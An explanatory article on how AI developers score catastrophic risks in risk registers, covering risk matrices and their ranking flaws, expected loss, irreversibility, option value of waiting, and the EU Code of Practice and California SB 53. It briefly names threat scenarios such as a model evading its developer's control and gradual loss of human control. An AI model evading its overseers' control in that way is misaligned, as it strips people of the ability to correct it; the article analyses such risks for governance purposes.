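# Scoring irreversibility, uncertainty and confidence for catastrophic risks in AI risk registers

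## What a risk register records and how an entry is scored

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it has identified. Each entry describes one risk and gives its score, its owner and the actions planned for it. Hospitals, banks and government departments keep registers, and researchers have urged companies that develop advanced AI to keep them too, for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The score usually combines judgements of how likely the event is and how bad it would be. Managers use the scores to decide which entries get money, staff and senior attention. If the method gives rare disasters low scores, the people who could act on them may never hear about them.

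*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a detailed template for cybersecurity risk registers. Each row has an identifier, a priority, a short description of the risk and a category, followed by the likelihood, the impact and an "exposure rating" that combines the two. The remaining columns cover the type, cost and description of the response, the risk owner (the person accountable for the entry) and the current status. Organisations can add or drop columns. NIST also suggests recording assumptions and reasoning in a separate "risk detail record" to keep the register short. Someone who reads only the register may therefore see a likelihood rated "low" without the reasoning behind it.

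The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization, whose terms India adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). It defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", which can be measured or estimated by expert judgment, and expressed as a number or in words. A register also needs to state the period that the likelihood covers, because a 2% chance each year adds up to about 18% over ten years. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the event happened. Many registers call it impact, and the standard calls it "consequence".

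### One entry from start to finish

Suppose an AI developer is worried about theft of its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The company and all its figures are invented.

Its staff begin by describing the risk. NIST recommends a full scenario, with a source, an event, a weakness, the asset at stake and the resulting harm. In their scenario, a criminal group uses an engineer's stolen login to copy the weights of the company's most capable model, removes the safety training, and uses the model to attack a regional power grid. The staff name the head of security as the risk's owner. They then score the risk on the company's scales, which have five classes each.

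| Class | Likelihood in one year | Severity of the worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under $1 million in damage |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $100 million to $1 billion, or up to 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| 5 | over 50% | over $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

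The staff first estimate the inherent risk, the risk before counting any controls. They put the chance of the whole scenario, theft and attack together, at 12% a year, which is likelihood class 4. Pairing the chance of the theft alone with the damage from a blackout would overstate the risk. A long blackout could cost $2 billion, which is severity class 5. The entry is catastrophic because its worst credible outcome falls in the highest severity class.

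The company then looks the entry up in its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood classes against severity classes with a priority in each cell. Some organisations fill the cells with colours or words. This company multiplies the two class numbers, so scores run from 1 to 25, and the entry's inherent score is 4 × 5 = 20.

The company's existing controls require physical security keys for every login, cap the amount of data that can leave its storage servers, and require two people to approve any access to the weights. With these in place, the staff lower their estimate to 0.8% a year, which is class 2. Severity stays at 5 because none of these controls would hinder a thief who already had a copy. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls, scores 2 × 5 = 10.

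The company's thresholds determine what happens next. A threshold is the value at which someone must mitigate an entry, escalate it to a more senior or more independent decision-maker, or refuse the activity behind it. At this company, an entry that scores 15 or more after controls goes to the board's risk committee, which can block a release. If the score is from 8 to 14, the owner writes an action plan and reviews it every quarter. Below 8, the owner only monitors the entry. The theft entry scores 10, so it stays with the head of security, and the model's release goes ahead without board discussion.

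If the staff had settled on 1.2% instead of 0.8%, the likelihood would have been class 3, the score would have been 15, and the decision would have gone to the board. But it is hard to see what evidence could separate those two figures for an event that has never happened to the company.

Some organisations multiply the estimates themselves instead of class numbers. NIST defines exposure as the product of likelihood and impact. For this entry, exposure is $240 million a year before controls (12% of $2 billion) and $16 million a year after them. The controls reduce exposure to a fifteenth but only halve the matrix score. This mismatch is one of several defects of the matrix, and it arises because class numbers are ranks rather than quantities.

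Inherent risk is partly hypothetical because, as NIST points out, an organisation has usually taken at least small steps against a risk by the time it writes the entry. NIST therefore mostly works with "current" risk, which is the risk after whatever management has done so far. Residual risk is also hard to pin down, because it depends on how well the controls work. According to the standard vocabulary, controls do not always have the effect that people assume, and residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. In the invented case, the drop from 12% to 0.8% is correct only if the security keys, data caps and approvals work as assumed, and the release depends on that drop.

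### What an AI developer's register should hold

The most specific proposal for AI developers comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. They suggest six fields for each risk:

- the risk owner
- the risk level, both inherent and residual, for the developer's riskiest model
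- key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the risk, such as a model's performance on certain tasks
- the status of mitigations, with key control indicators that measure how well they work
- a mapping that lists which control level must be in place at each level of the risk indicators, and the residual risk to expect
- an action plan with timelines, responsibilities and resources

This register differs from an ordinary one in its mapping, a set of if-then rules that the developer fixes in advance. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot reach that level, development must stop until it can. For the theft entry, the risk indicator might be the model's hacking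 ability, which makes a stolen copy more dangerous, and the control indicator might be how often hired testers reach the weights.

The rules are based on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. When severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability limit on a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, and it is much stricter. Catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,155 years of continuous flying.

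The six fields include no rating for irreversibility (the extent to which the harm cannot be undone, however much anyone spends afterwards), velocity (the time from trigger to serious harm) or confidence (a grade for the quality and quantity of the evidence behind an estimate). Likelihood and severity appear only as a combined risk level, so a reader could not tell whether a "high" came from a frequent, moderate loss or an unlikely catastrophe. Campos and colleagues offer the list as a suggestion, and elsewhere in their framework they ask developers to estimate probabilities and severities for detailed scenarios. Those figures could be recorded in other documents, but people sorting the register would not see them there.

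AI companies follow the textbook method less closely. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These are levels of model performance that trigger particular safeguards. They use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk and often leave out factors outside the model that also affect the likelihood of harm, such as who would want to misuse it. Many developers have also moved from assessing inherent and residual risk to assessing "marginal" risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise gradually without anyone noticing, because each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

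### What the rules require

In the European Union, the main document is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the few companies whose models are advanced enough to count as carrying "systemic risk".

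Measure 3.4 of the chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They can express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in words or in numbers. The examples include a verbal score alone, such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The invented company's score of 10 would fit this measure, and so would a full probability distribution, though the distribution would give a reviewer far more information. Separate provisions on risk tiers and safety margins govern whether a risk is acceptable.

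Signatories also report their estimates to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report must compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. This is close to the distinction between residual and inherent risk, though the Code does not use those terms for it.

California took a different route with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. The text of the statute, which the archive of AI laws AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two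 outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes some risks, including those from information already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

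The definition quantifies severity but not likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could cover a 5% chance or a 0.05% chance, so a developer that wants a percentage has to choose its own. The list of roles also narrows the definition in ways that a severity scale would not. The invented company took its class 5 figures from the statute, but if the thieves direct the attack on the grid themselves, the condition about human oversight may exclude it, even if it causes $2 billion in damage. The definition does cover storing a model, so a theft that led to expert help with a biological weapon could qualify.

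### What outsiders can see

AI developers mostly keep their registers private. The public sees a safety framework, which describes how a company assesses and handles risks in general, and a risk report or similar document about a particular model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redaction where they can and keep the full version for five years. Summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its own models go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU Code also provides for public summaries, with sensitive parts removed, but only where publication is necessary to assess or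 reduce systemic risk.

Outsiders can learn that a company considers a risk low, but they often cannot learn which likelihood, severity class or threshold led to that judgement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

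Auditors also do this kind of checking. They are independent of the people who own the risks, and they gather evidence on whether the organisation's risk management is adequate and works as described. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a register should record the scope and assumptions behind each round of risk identification, the methods used and every later change, so that an auditor can trace how an entry reached its current form.

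## Why likelihood times impact ranks catastrophic entries low

Multiplying class numbers for likelihood and impact can put the worst risk in a register at the bottom of the list. Suppose a second AI developer has four entries in its register. Its staff estimate each entry's yearly likelihood and cost, with deaths and injuries converted into dollars. They sort the estimates into numbered classes and multiply the two numbers for each entry.

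| Class | Likelihood in one year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | under $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 3% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 3% to 10% | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 | 50% or more | $10 billion or more |

| Entry | Likelihood | Cost | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong answers to customers | 90% | $2 million | 5 × 3 = 15 | $1.8 million |
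| B. Data leak through an agent | 20% | $50 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $10 million |
| C. Stolen weights | 2% | $5 billion | 2 × 4 = 8 | $100 million |
| D. Decisive help with a biological attack | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $1 billion |

The agent in entry B is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself and has access to customers' files. In entry D, attackers succeed only because the company's model helps them.

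The last column multiplies the estimates themselves, which gives the average cost per year over the very long run. By that measure D is the worst entry, more than 500 times worse than A. The scores rank the four entries in the opposite order. If this company also sends entries that score 15 or more to its board and requires an action plan for those that score 8 or more, the board will discuss wrong answers to customers, while the owner of the biological attack entry will only have to monitor it.

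### Where the reversal comes from

Class numbers are only ranks, so their product has no defined meaning. Any other numbers in the same order could replace them. The company could label its severity classes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 without changing any estimate or boundary, and D would then score 20 and move from last place to first. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods.

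Multiplying ranks also lowers the scores of extreme entries. If every class on both scales starts ten times higher than the one below, going down one class in likelihood and up one in severity leaves the expected loss about the same. The cells 5 × 1, 4 × 2, 3 × 3, 2 × 4 and 1 × 5 then cover the same range of expected losses, but their scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. A mid-scale risk therefore scores almost twice as much as a rare catastrophe with the same expected loss. Frequent minor losses also score too low, though that matters less. Whenever two five-point ranks are multiplied, an entry in the lowest likelihood class can't score more than 5. If only entries scoring 8 or more get an action plan, an event in that class, such as one with a 0.4% chance per year, never gets one, however many people it could kill.

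The top severity class adds to the problem because it has no ceiling. D would be in class 5 and get the same score whether it cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. At $10 billion, its expected loss would be $10 million a year, the same as B's.

The classes are also wide, especially for severity. A and B share severity class 3, although B costs 25 times as much. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this problem, in which very different risks get identical ratings, "range compression". In this register, severity classes 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100, while likelihood classes 2 to 4 span factors of only about 3 to 6. C costs 100 times as much as B and is a tenth as likely, so its expected loss is ten times higher. But its higher cost raises it by only one severity class, while its lower likelihood drops it by two likelihood classes.

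### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Better colours or numbers in the cells might seem to solve this. Cox worked out how far they can. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through the argument for a matrix with red cells for the highest priority, green for the lowest, and at least one colour in between. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the true risk is their product. Cox sets three conditions:

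- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if likelihood and severity both rise and take a risk from a green cell to a red one, it must pass through another colour on the way. A tiny change in the estimates then can't move it from the lowest priority to the highest.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

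Cell edges in the grid are horizontal or vertical, but points with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises to keep the product constant. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a curve through the middle of that edge would enter both cells, and some points above the curve in the green cell would be riskier than some points below it in the red cell. This would break weak consistency, so red and green cells cannot share an edge.

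A similar argument applies to the bottom row, which holds the lowest likelihood class. The curve for a small enough risk runs through every cell in that row, including the green one in the corner, so a red cell in the row would contain some risks smaller than some in the green corner. Cox proves from all three conditions that the whole bottom row and the whole left column must be green, and that the next row and column can't contain any red. Only one colouring is possible for a three-colour matrix with three or four classes on each side.

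So a matrix that meets all the conditions colours every entry in the lowest likelihood class green, whatever its severity. This is reasonable when severity is capped at 1, because a low likelihood then guarantees a fairly low risk. But D's severity class has no upper limit, so the expected losses in its cell range from almost nothing to any amount. Neither red nor green would satisfy weak consistency. That leaves an intermediate colour, which gives a manager very little guidance.

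Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless", or worse than a random ranking, when severe risks tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely. The four-entry register has this pattern, and its scores put all six pairs of entries in the wrong order. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average. The pattern is common in practice, according to Eight to Late. Even without it, according to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

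These are mathematical results, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in real registers. A matrix will still rank a likely disaster above an unlikely nuisance. It is least reliable for comparing an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, which AI risk registers constantly require.

### Matrices in the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel selected 30 papers from a petroleum engineering database, all published since 2000, that recommended risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than the red cells.

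Thomas and colleagues' main example is a drilling operation that loses fluid into the rock. This has three possible outcomes, the worst of which is a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas. The likelihoods come from an earlier industry article, and the costs are the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues used for each class.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Cost | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
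| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

This is the same reversal as in the invented register, though the gap between the first two outcomes is too small to matter. The $50 million is also an assumption, because the top class covers everything above $20 million. Thomas and colleagues point out that this class would include a loss of $50 billion, about what the Macondo blowout cost BP. For a loss that large, the score would still be 12, but the expected loss would be $2.5 billion.

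Thomas and colleagues also show how much the ranking depends on arbitrary choices. Five of the 30 papers number the worst class 1, so the lowest score is the most urgent. With this numbering, the drilling scores become 6, 8 and 5, and the blowout moves from last place to first. In the invented register, D would move from last to second. The ranking also changed in three of four tests in which Thomas and colleagues gradually widened the classes on one scale.

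Thomas and colleagues measure the distortion with a "lie factor", which is the percentage change in the underlying quantity divided by the percentage change in the score. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint cost rises by 380% between class 3 and class 4, from $625,000 to $3 million. The class number rises by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. Among nine papers with enough numbers for the calculation, the highest average lie factor was 5,935, on a likelihood scale. The cost scales would all have had infinite lie factors if Thomas and colleagues had included the open-ended top class.

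The 30 papers contain published demonstrations, and companies may be more careful with their own registers. Thomas and colleagues did not test whether matrices led to worse decisions, but they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They argue that the people who recommend the method should have to prove it works.

### How people read a matrix

Some people might judge a risk by its position on the grid instead of its score. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested how well members of the British public can do this with imaginary flood risks. The matrices followed the design of the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood class is five times higher than the one below.

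In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices: a standard one, one with square cells, or one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood defence projects had reduced a likelihood more. People with the standard matrix got 7.60 right on average and people with the text got 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only people with the growing-cell matrix scored significantly higher than those with the text, averaging 7.75, and the effect was small.

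The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the classes. Half the participants saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one before. The average score was 7.61 out of 18 with the usual labels and 10.39 with the new ones. The improvement remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the new labels. So even after the explanation, people found it hard to remember that the step from 4 to 5 was much bigger than the step from 1 to 2.

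When participants could reduce either the likelihood or the impact of a flood, they slightly preferred to reduce the impact, so they did not neglect severity. This suggests that catastrophes rank low more because of the arithmetic than because of the people reading the matrix. The experiments can't settle that, because each matrix showed only one or two risks, most participants had no experience with matrices, and Sutherland and colleagues did not test multiplied scores. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register contains a matrix with growing cells, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the same research team.

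### The case for keeping the matrix

Matrices are cheap and quick, and they get people talking about risks. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, lists many of their limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Even Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that starts a discussion of the risks helps. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) "strongly recommended" matrices to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, because matrices let them compare risks and set priorities. It also advised these companies not to rely on any single technique.

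It is hard to tell how far developers followed this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that seems to set its capability thresholds by likelihood times severity, but finds minimal detail on how the developer determines either one. Without that detail, an outsider can't check the framework for the reversal. The review recommends explicitly estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk.

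Expected loss is a fair standard for judging a matrix, even though companies use matrices because they lack reliable figures for likelihood and cost. Someone who puts a risk in a class from 0.5% to 3% has already made a rough numerical estimate. A company can combine such estimates more sensibly with no extra effort if the classes on both scales all grow by the same factor and it adds the class numbers instead of multiplying them.

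Suppose the company replaces its scales with classes that each span a factor of ten. Likelihood class 1 covers 0.1% to 1%, class 2 covers 1% to 10%, and class 3 covers 10% to 100%. Severity class 1 covers $1 million to $10 million, and class 7, the highest, covers $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

| Entry | Likelihood class | Severity class | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
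| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Adding the new likelihood and severity class numbers puts all four entries in the right order. Each class number counts tenfold steps, which makes it a rough logarithm, and adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Multiplying the new class numbers would still leave D below C. The long severity scale is also necessary, because if it stopped at class 5, for everything above $10 billion, D's total would be only 6 and it would tie with C.

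The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a matrix from the International Maritime Organization that adds a frequency index to a severity index. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic scales are better at separating hazards of very different sizes.

The result is still coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that with tenfold classes, the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell. Two entries whose totals differ by 1 could therefore be in the wrong order, though entries that differ by 2 or more are ranked correctly if the estimates are right. The Ministry advises using matrices as a first sift, and not as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. If a company has already written down its estimates, the simplest solution is to show them next to the score in the register so that anyone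 can multiply them.

### When expected loss is not enough

Ranking by expected loss puts D first if its 0.1% likelihood is roughly right. But expected loss is an average, and averages are most useful for losses that happen often and that the organisation survives. A happens in nine years out of ten, so the company can budget for it. D's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but D costs nothing in nearly every year and $1 trillion in the year it happens. A company worth $50 billion could pay $1 billion a year for a long time, but D would destroy it, leaving no later years in which to recover the money. Two entries with the same expected loss can therefore pose very different threats to the organisation's survival.

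The ranking also depends on whose losses the register counts. The owners of that company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the other $950 billion of damage from D falls on people outside the company. For the owners, D's expected loss is only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, which is less than C's $100 million. A register that records only the company's own losses would rank stolen weights above a biological attack even if its arithmetic were correct.

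Expected loss is easier to defend when the harm is mostly deaths. If the staff value each life at $10 million, D's $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and its expected loss to 100 deaths a year. Expected loss therefore treats a 0.1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths the same as 100 certain deaths every year. One argument for this is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die at the same time. An organisation that pays extra to prevent deaths that come all at once will save fewer lives on average for the same money. Mass deaths may do further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or bringing down a government, but the company can account for that by raising the severity estimate and still use expected loss.

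Human extinction is harder to score because it isn't clear what figure the staff should enter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers can argue that their systems are safe, points out that with even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The expected loss would then be infinite at any likelihood above zero. A 10% chance of extinction would score the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, and only a control that removed the risk completely would lower the score.

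The paper's answer is the principle, from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner of a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives the owner a stopping point, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide in some other way how much safety is enough.

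*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries with long experience of catastrophic risk: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against events they consider unacceptable, instead of relying on averages alone. To give such a guarantee, they show that a system meets precise safety criteria in specified scenarios. Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI, but acknowledge that these guarantees are hard to give for current models, because developers train them on data instead of designing each part and can't fully explain how they work.

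## Irreversibility and speed of onset

Two risks with the same likelihood and severity can need different treatment if one is harder to reverse or develops faster. Engineers can rebuild a burnt-out data centre, for example, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. A company may have months to respond to a slow failure and no time to respond to a fast one. People who design risk assessments have therefore proposed rating irreversibility and velocity (speed of onset) separately from likelihood and severity.

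### What irreversibility measures

Irreversibility is the extent to which a harm cannot be undone, however much is spent. It is easy to confuse with severity, duration and the cost of repair.

Irreversibility is separate from both severity and duration. Nobody can make a leaked home address secret again, but for most people the harm is small. The $2 billion blackout in the stolen weights example is far more severe, yet grid operators know how to restore power. Residents may have to leave a contaminated town for 30 years and then move back, whereas a fire can destroy the only copy of an archive in an hour. The cost of repair comes closest to irreversibility, but a harm has a repair cost only if it can be repaired. That cost already counts towards severity, so a register that also includes it under irreversibility counts it twice. Compensation isn't repair, since an insurer can pay a family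 after a death but can't undo the death.

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) made these distinctions in a 1998 report on global environmental risks. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed its criteria in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). Their list has separate criteria for persistence, meaning how long the damage lasts, and reversibility, meaning whether people can restore the situation that existed before the damage.

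The European Commission's code of practice for AI models uses a looser definition. A risk counts as "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it creates permanent changes, or lasting changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right. The definition therefore covers both harm that could be repaired with enormous effort and harm that could never be repaired. That is good enough for a yes-or-no check, but a rating should distinguish between them.

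### Four hard cases

When a developer posts a model's weights online, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't get the copies back. The release is irreversible, but it isn't itself a harm, and its permanence hardly matters if the model can do little damage. The irreversibility rating should apply to the harm in the entry's scenario, which might be a wave of fraud or an epidemic.

The register should also record the permanent release of a model's weights under controls, because the release removes some of those controls. When a model's risks are unacceptable, the European Commission's code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A company can do that with a model on its own servers but not with copies on other people's. The code's requirement to secure a model's weights also ends once the company publishes or securely deletes them. One safeguard the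 code suggests is holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually.

A pandemic can end in three years, and the economy may recover soon after, but the deaths are permanent. An event can therefore end without being reversed. But if any death were enough to rate an entry as fully irreversible, a fatal car crash would get the same rating as the collapse of civilisation.

The irreversibility rating should cover only the harm that puts the entry in its severity class, so that a single death during a $2 billion blackout doesn't decide the rating. The scale also has to distinguish between permanent losses after which a society recovers and losses that destroy its ability to recover. Chin (2025) draws a similar line in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, where catastrophic risks include those that could kill several million people, and existential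 risks are the subset that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

**Gradual loss of human control.** Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. In a gradual case, companies and governments might hand one task after another to AI systems because they are cheaper or better. An organisation could reverse each step at the time. Ten years later, the people who used to do the work may have retired without training replacements, and the organisation may depend on systems that no employee understands.

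The rating then depends on when someone tries to undo the change. A register that rates reversibility at the first step will show the risk as easy to reverse. It makes more sense to rate it at the point when people would probably notice the problem and act, even though that date is hard to estimate.

Caution can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a developer holds back a biology model for two years because it might help someone build a weapon, and a new treatment arrives two years late as a result. The delay is temporary, but some patients die in the meantime, and their deaths are as permanent as deaths in a pandemic. A consistent scale has to give both harms the same irreversibility rating, although their likelihoods and the numbers of people affected may be very different.

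### What it is worth to wait

Economists have worked out how much irreversibility should count against an option. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher did this for the choice of whether to develop a natural area. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). When better information is coming, a decision-maker who considers only expected outcomes based on current information will be too quick to do something irreversible. That decision-maker leaves out the quasi-option value, which is the extra value of keeping a choice open while learning more. This value exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

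A two-period example shows where it comes from. A developer has a model with a 0.9 chance of being safe and a 0.1 chance of being dangerous. Dollar figures are in millions and include harm to outsiders.

| Choice | First period | Second period if safe | Second period if dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | 10 | −150 | 4 |
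| Wait, learn, and release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now and withdraw before any loss | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

Releasing the model now earns 10 for certain, followed by a 0.9 chance of earning 10 more and a 0.1 chance of a permanent loss of 150. The expected total is 10 + 9 − 15 = 4. A company that compares this with never releasing, which earns 0, releases the model. But if it waits for one period and learns whether the model is safe, its expected earnings are 0.9 × 10 = 9.

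The quasi-option value is the part of that 9 that comes from learning. If the company waited and learned nothing, a release in the second period would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so it wouldn't release the model and would earn 0. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9. Subtracting that from the 4 the company expects from releasing now gives −5, so an immediate release no longer looks worthwhile.

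A safe model earns 10 in the second period whether the company releases it now or waits, so those earnings don't affect the choice. Waiting gives up the 10 from the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15. With a loss of 150, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 10/150, or about 6.7%. Releasing now is still better than never releasing until the chance reaches 12.5%. Between 6.7% and 12.5%, a company that considers only those two options will release now, even though waiting is better.

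This argument supports delay only for some risks. At a 0.1% chance of danger, the loss would have to exceed 10,000, a thousand times the first period's earnings, for waiting to be the better choice. Some catastrophes are that large, but many entries in a register are not.

Waiting is better only if the company also learns enough in the meantime. Suppose its safety test never fails a safe model but misses some dangerous ones. If it misses half of them, waiting is worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, less than the 4 from releasing now. Waiting is the better choice only if the test misses fewer than a third. If the danger appears only when many people use the model, the company learns little by waiting, so a small release that it can withdraw may be more useful than either a full release or a delay.

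### Precaution closes options too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that it can be worth paying to keep options open, but he objects to treating only one side of a decision as irreversible. A country that spends money on cutting greenhouse gas emissions cannot get it back or use it for anything else. If a regulator delays a good medicine, some patients die. In a trivial sense every decision is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A rule against irreversible steps could therefore forbid both action and inaction.

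The objection applies to AI. The preamble to the European Commission's code endorses the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. If the delayed treatment would have saved enough lives, the first period of the example might be worth 20 instead of 10. Releasing now would then be worth 14, and the company would be wrong to wait.

One reply is that the two-period method already handles this, because the harm from waiting appears in the first column. The objection is stronger against a rule applied to only one side than against a rating applied to both. Another reply is that delay usually leaves more options open than release. A company that waits can still release the model next year, but it can't take back weights it has published. Waiting keeps the decision open, but a later release can't help patients who die before then. A delay can also become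 permanent if the team breaks up or a temporary ban never ends.

Companies can sometimes avoid this choice by using methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. The same preamble encourages such methods but notes that this precision takes more technical effort. When these methods aren't possible, the fairest solution is to also rate the irreversible losses a control would cause and record them in the entry's action plan.

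### Velocity and the time to respond

In the example, releasing now earned 19 because the company noticed the danger and withdrew the model before the loss. If withdrawal succeeds only some of the time, releasing now is worth between 4 and 19, and it beats waiting if withdrawal succeeds more than one time in three. The chance of success depends on how fast the harm arrives and how fast the company reacts.

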